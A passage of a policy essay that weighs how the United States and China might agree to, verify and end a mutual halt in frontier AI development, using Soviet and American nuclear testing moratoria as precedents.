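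At the second step, Beijing has reason to object, because a matching halt would keep China in second place, at least in models, and Chinese leaders might suspect that this was the purpose. They would be more likely to agree if the halt was short, if the chip controls did not tighten during it, and if they feared an accident themselves. They might also wait to see whether the United States continued its halt without them. The Soviet Union began another unilateral halt to nuclear testing in August 1985 and extended it several times, but the United States never joined, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987.

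During the third step, the possible loss depends on how quickly inspectors would notice a violation. A short first period also helps, because a slow secret project cannot gain much in six months. Governments could accept rough methods at the start and demand better ones as a condition of renewal.

The objection applies again at the fourth step, when each government asks who has gained from the halt so far. American and Chinese officials might each notice that the other country had installed more chips during the halt, and conclude that another six months would leave their own country worse off. Each government would also worry about being the second to resume. In 1961 the Soviet Union prepared in secret to resume nuclear testing and gave only a day or two of warning, and the United States took months to resume its own tests in the atmosphere. An agreement could require each side to give notice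 of a restart at least as far in advance as the slower side needs to get its own project running. That would remove most of the advantage of resuming first, as long as inspectors could see the preparations.
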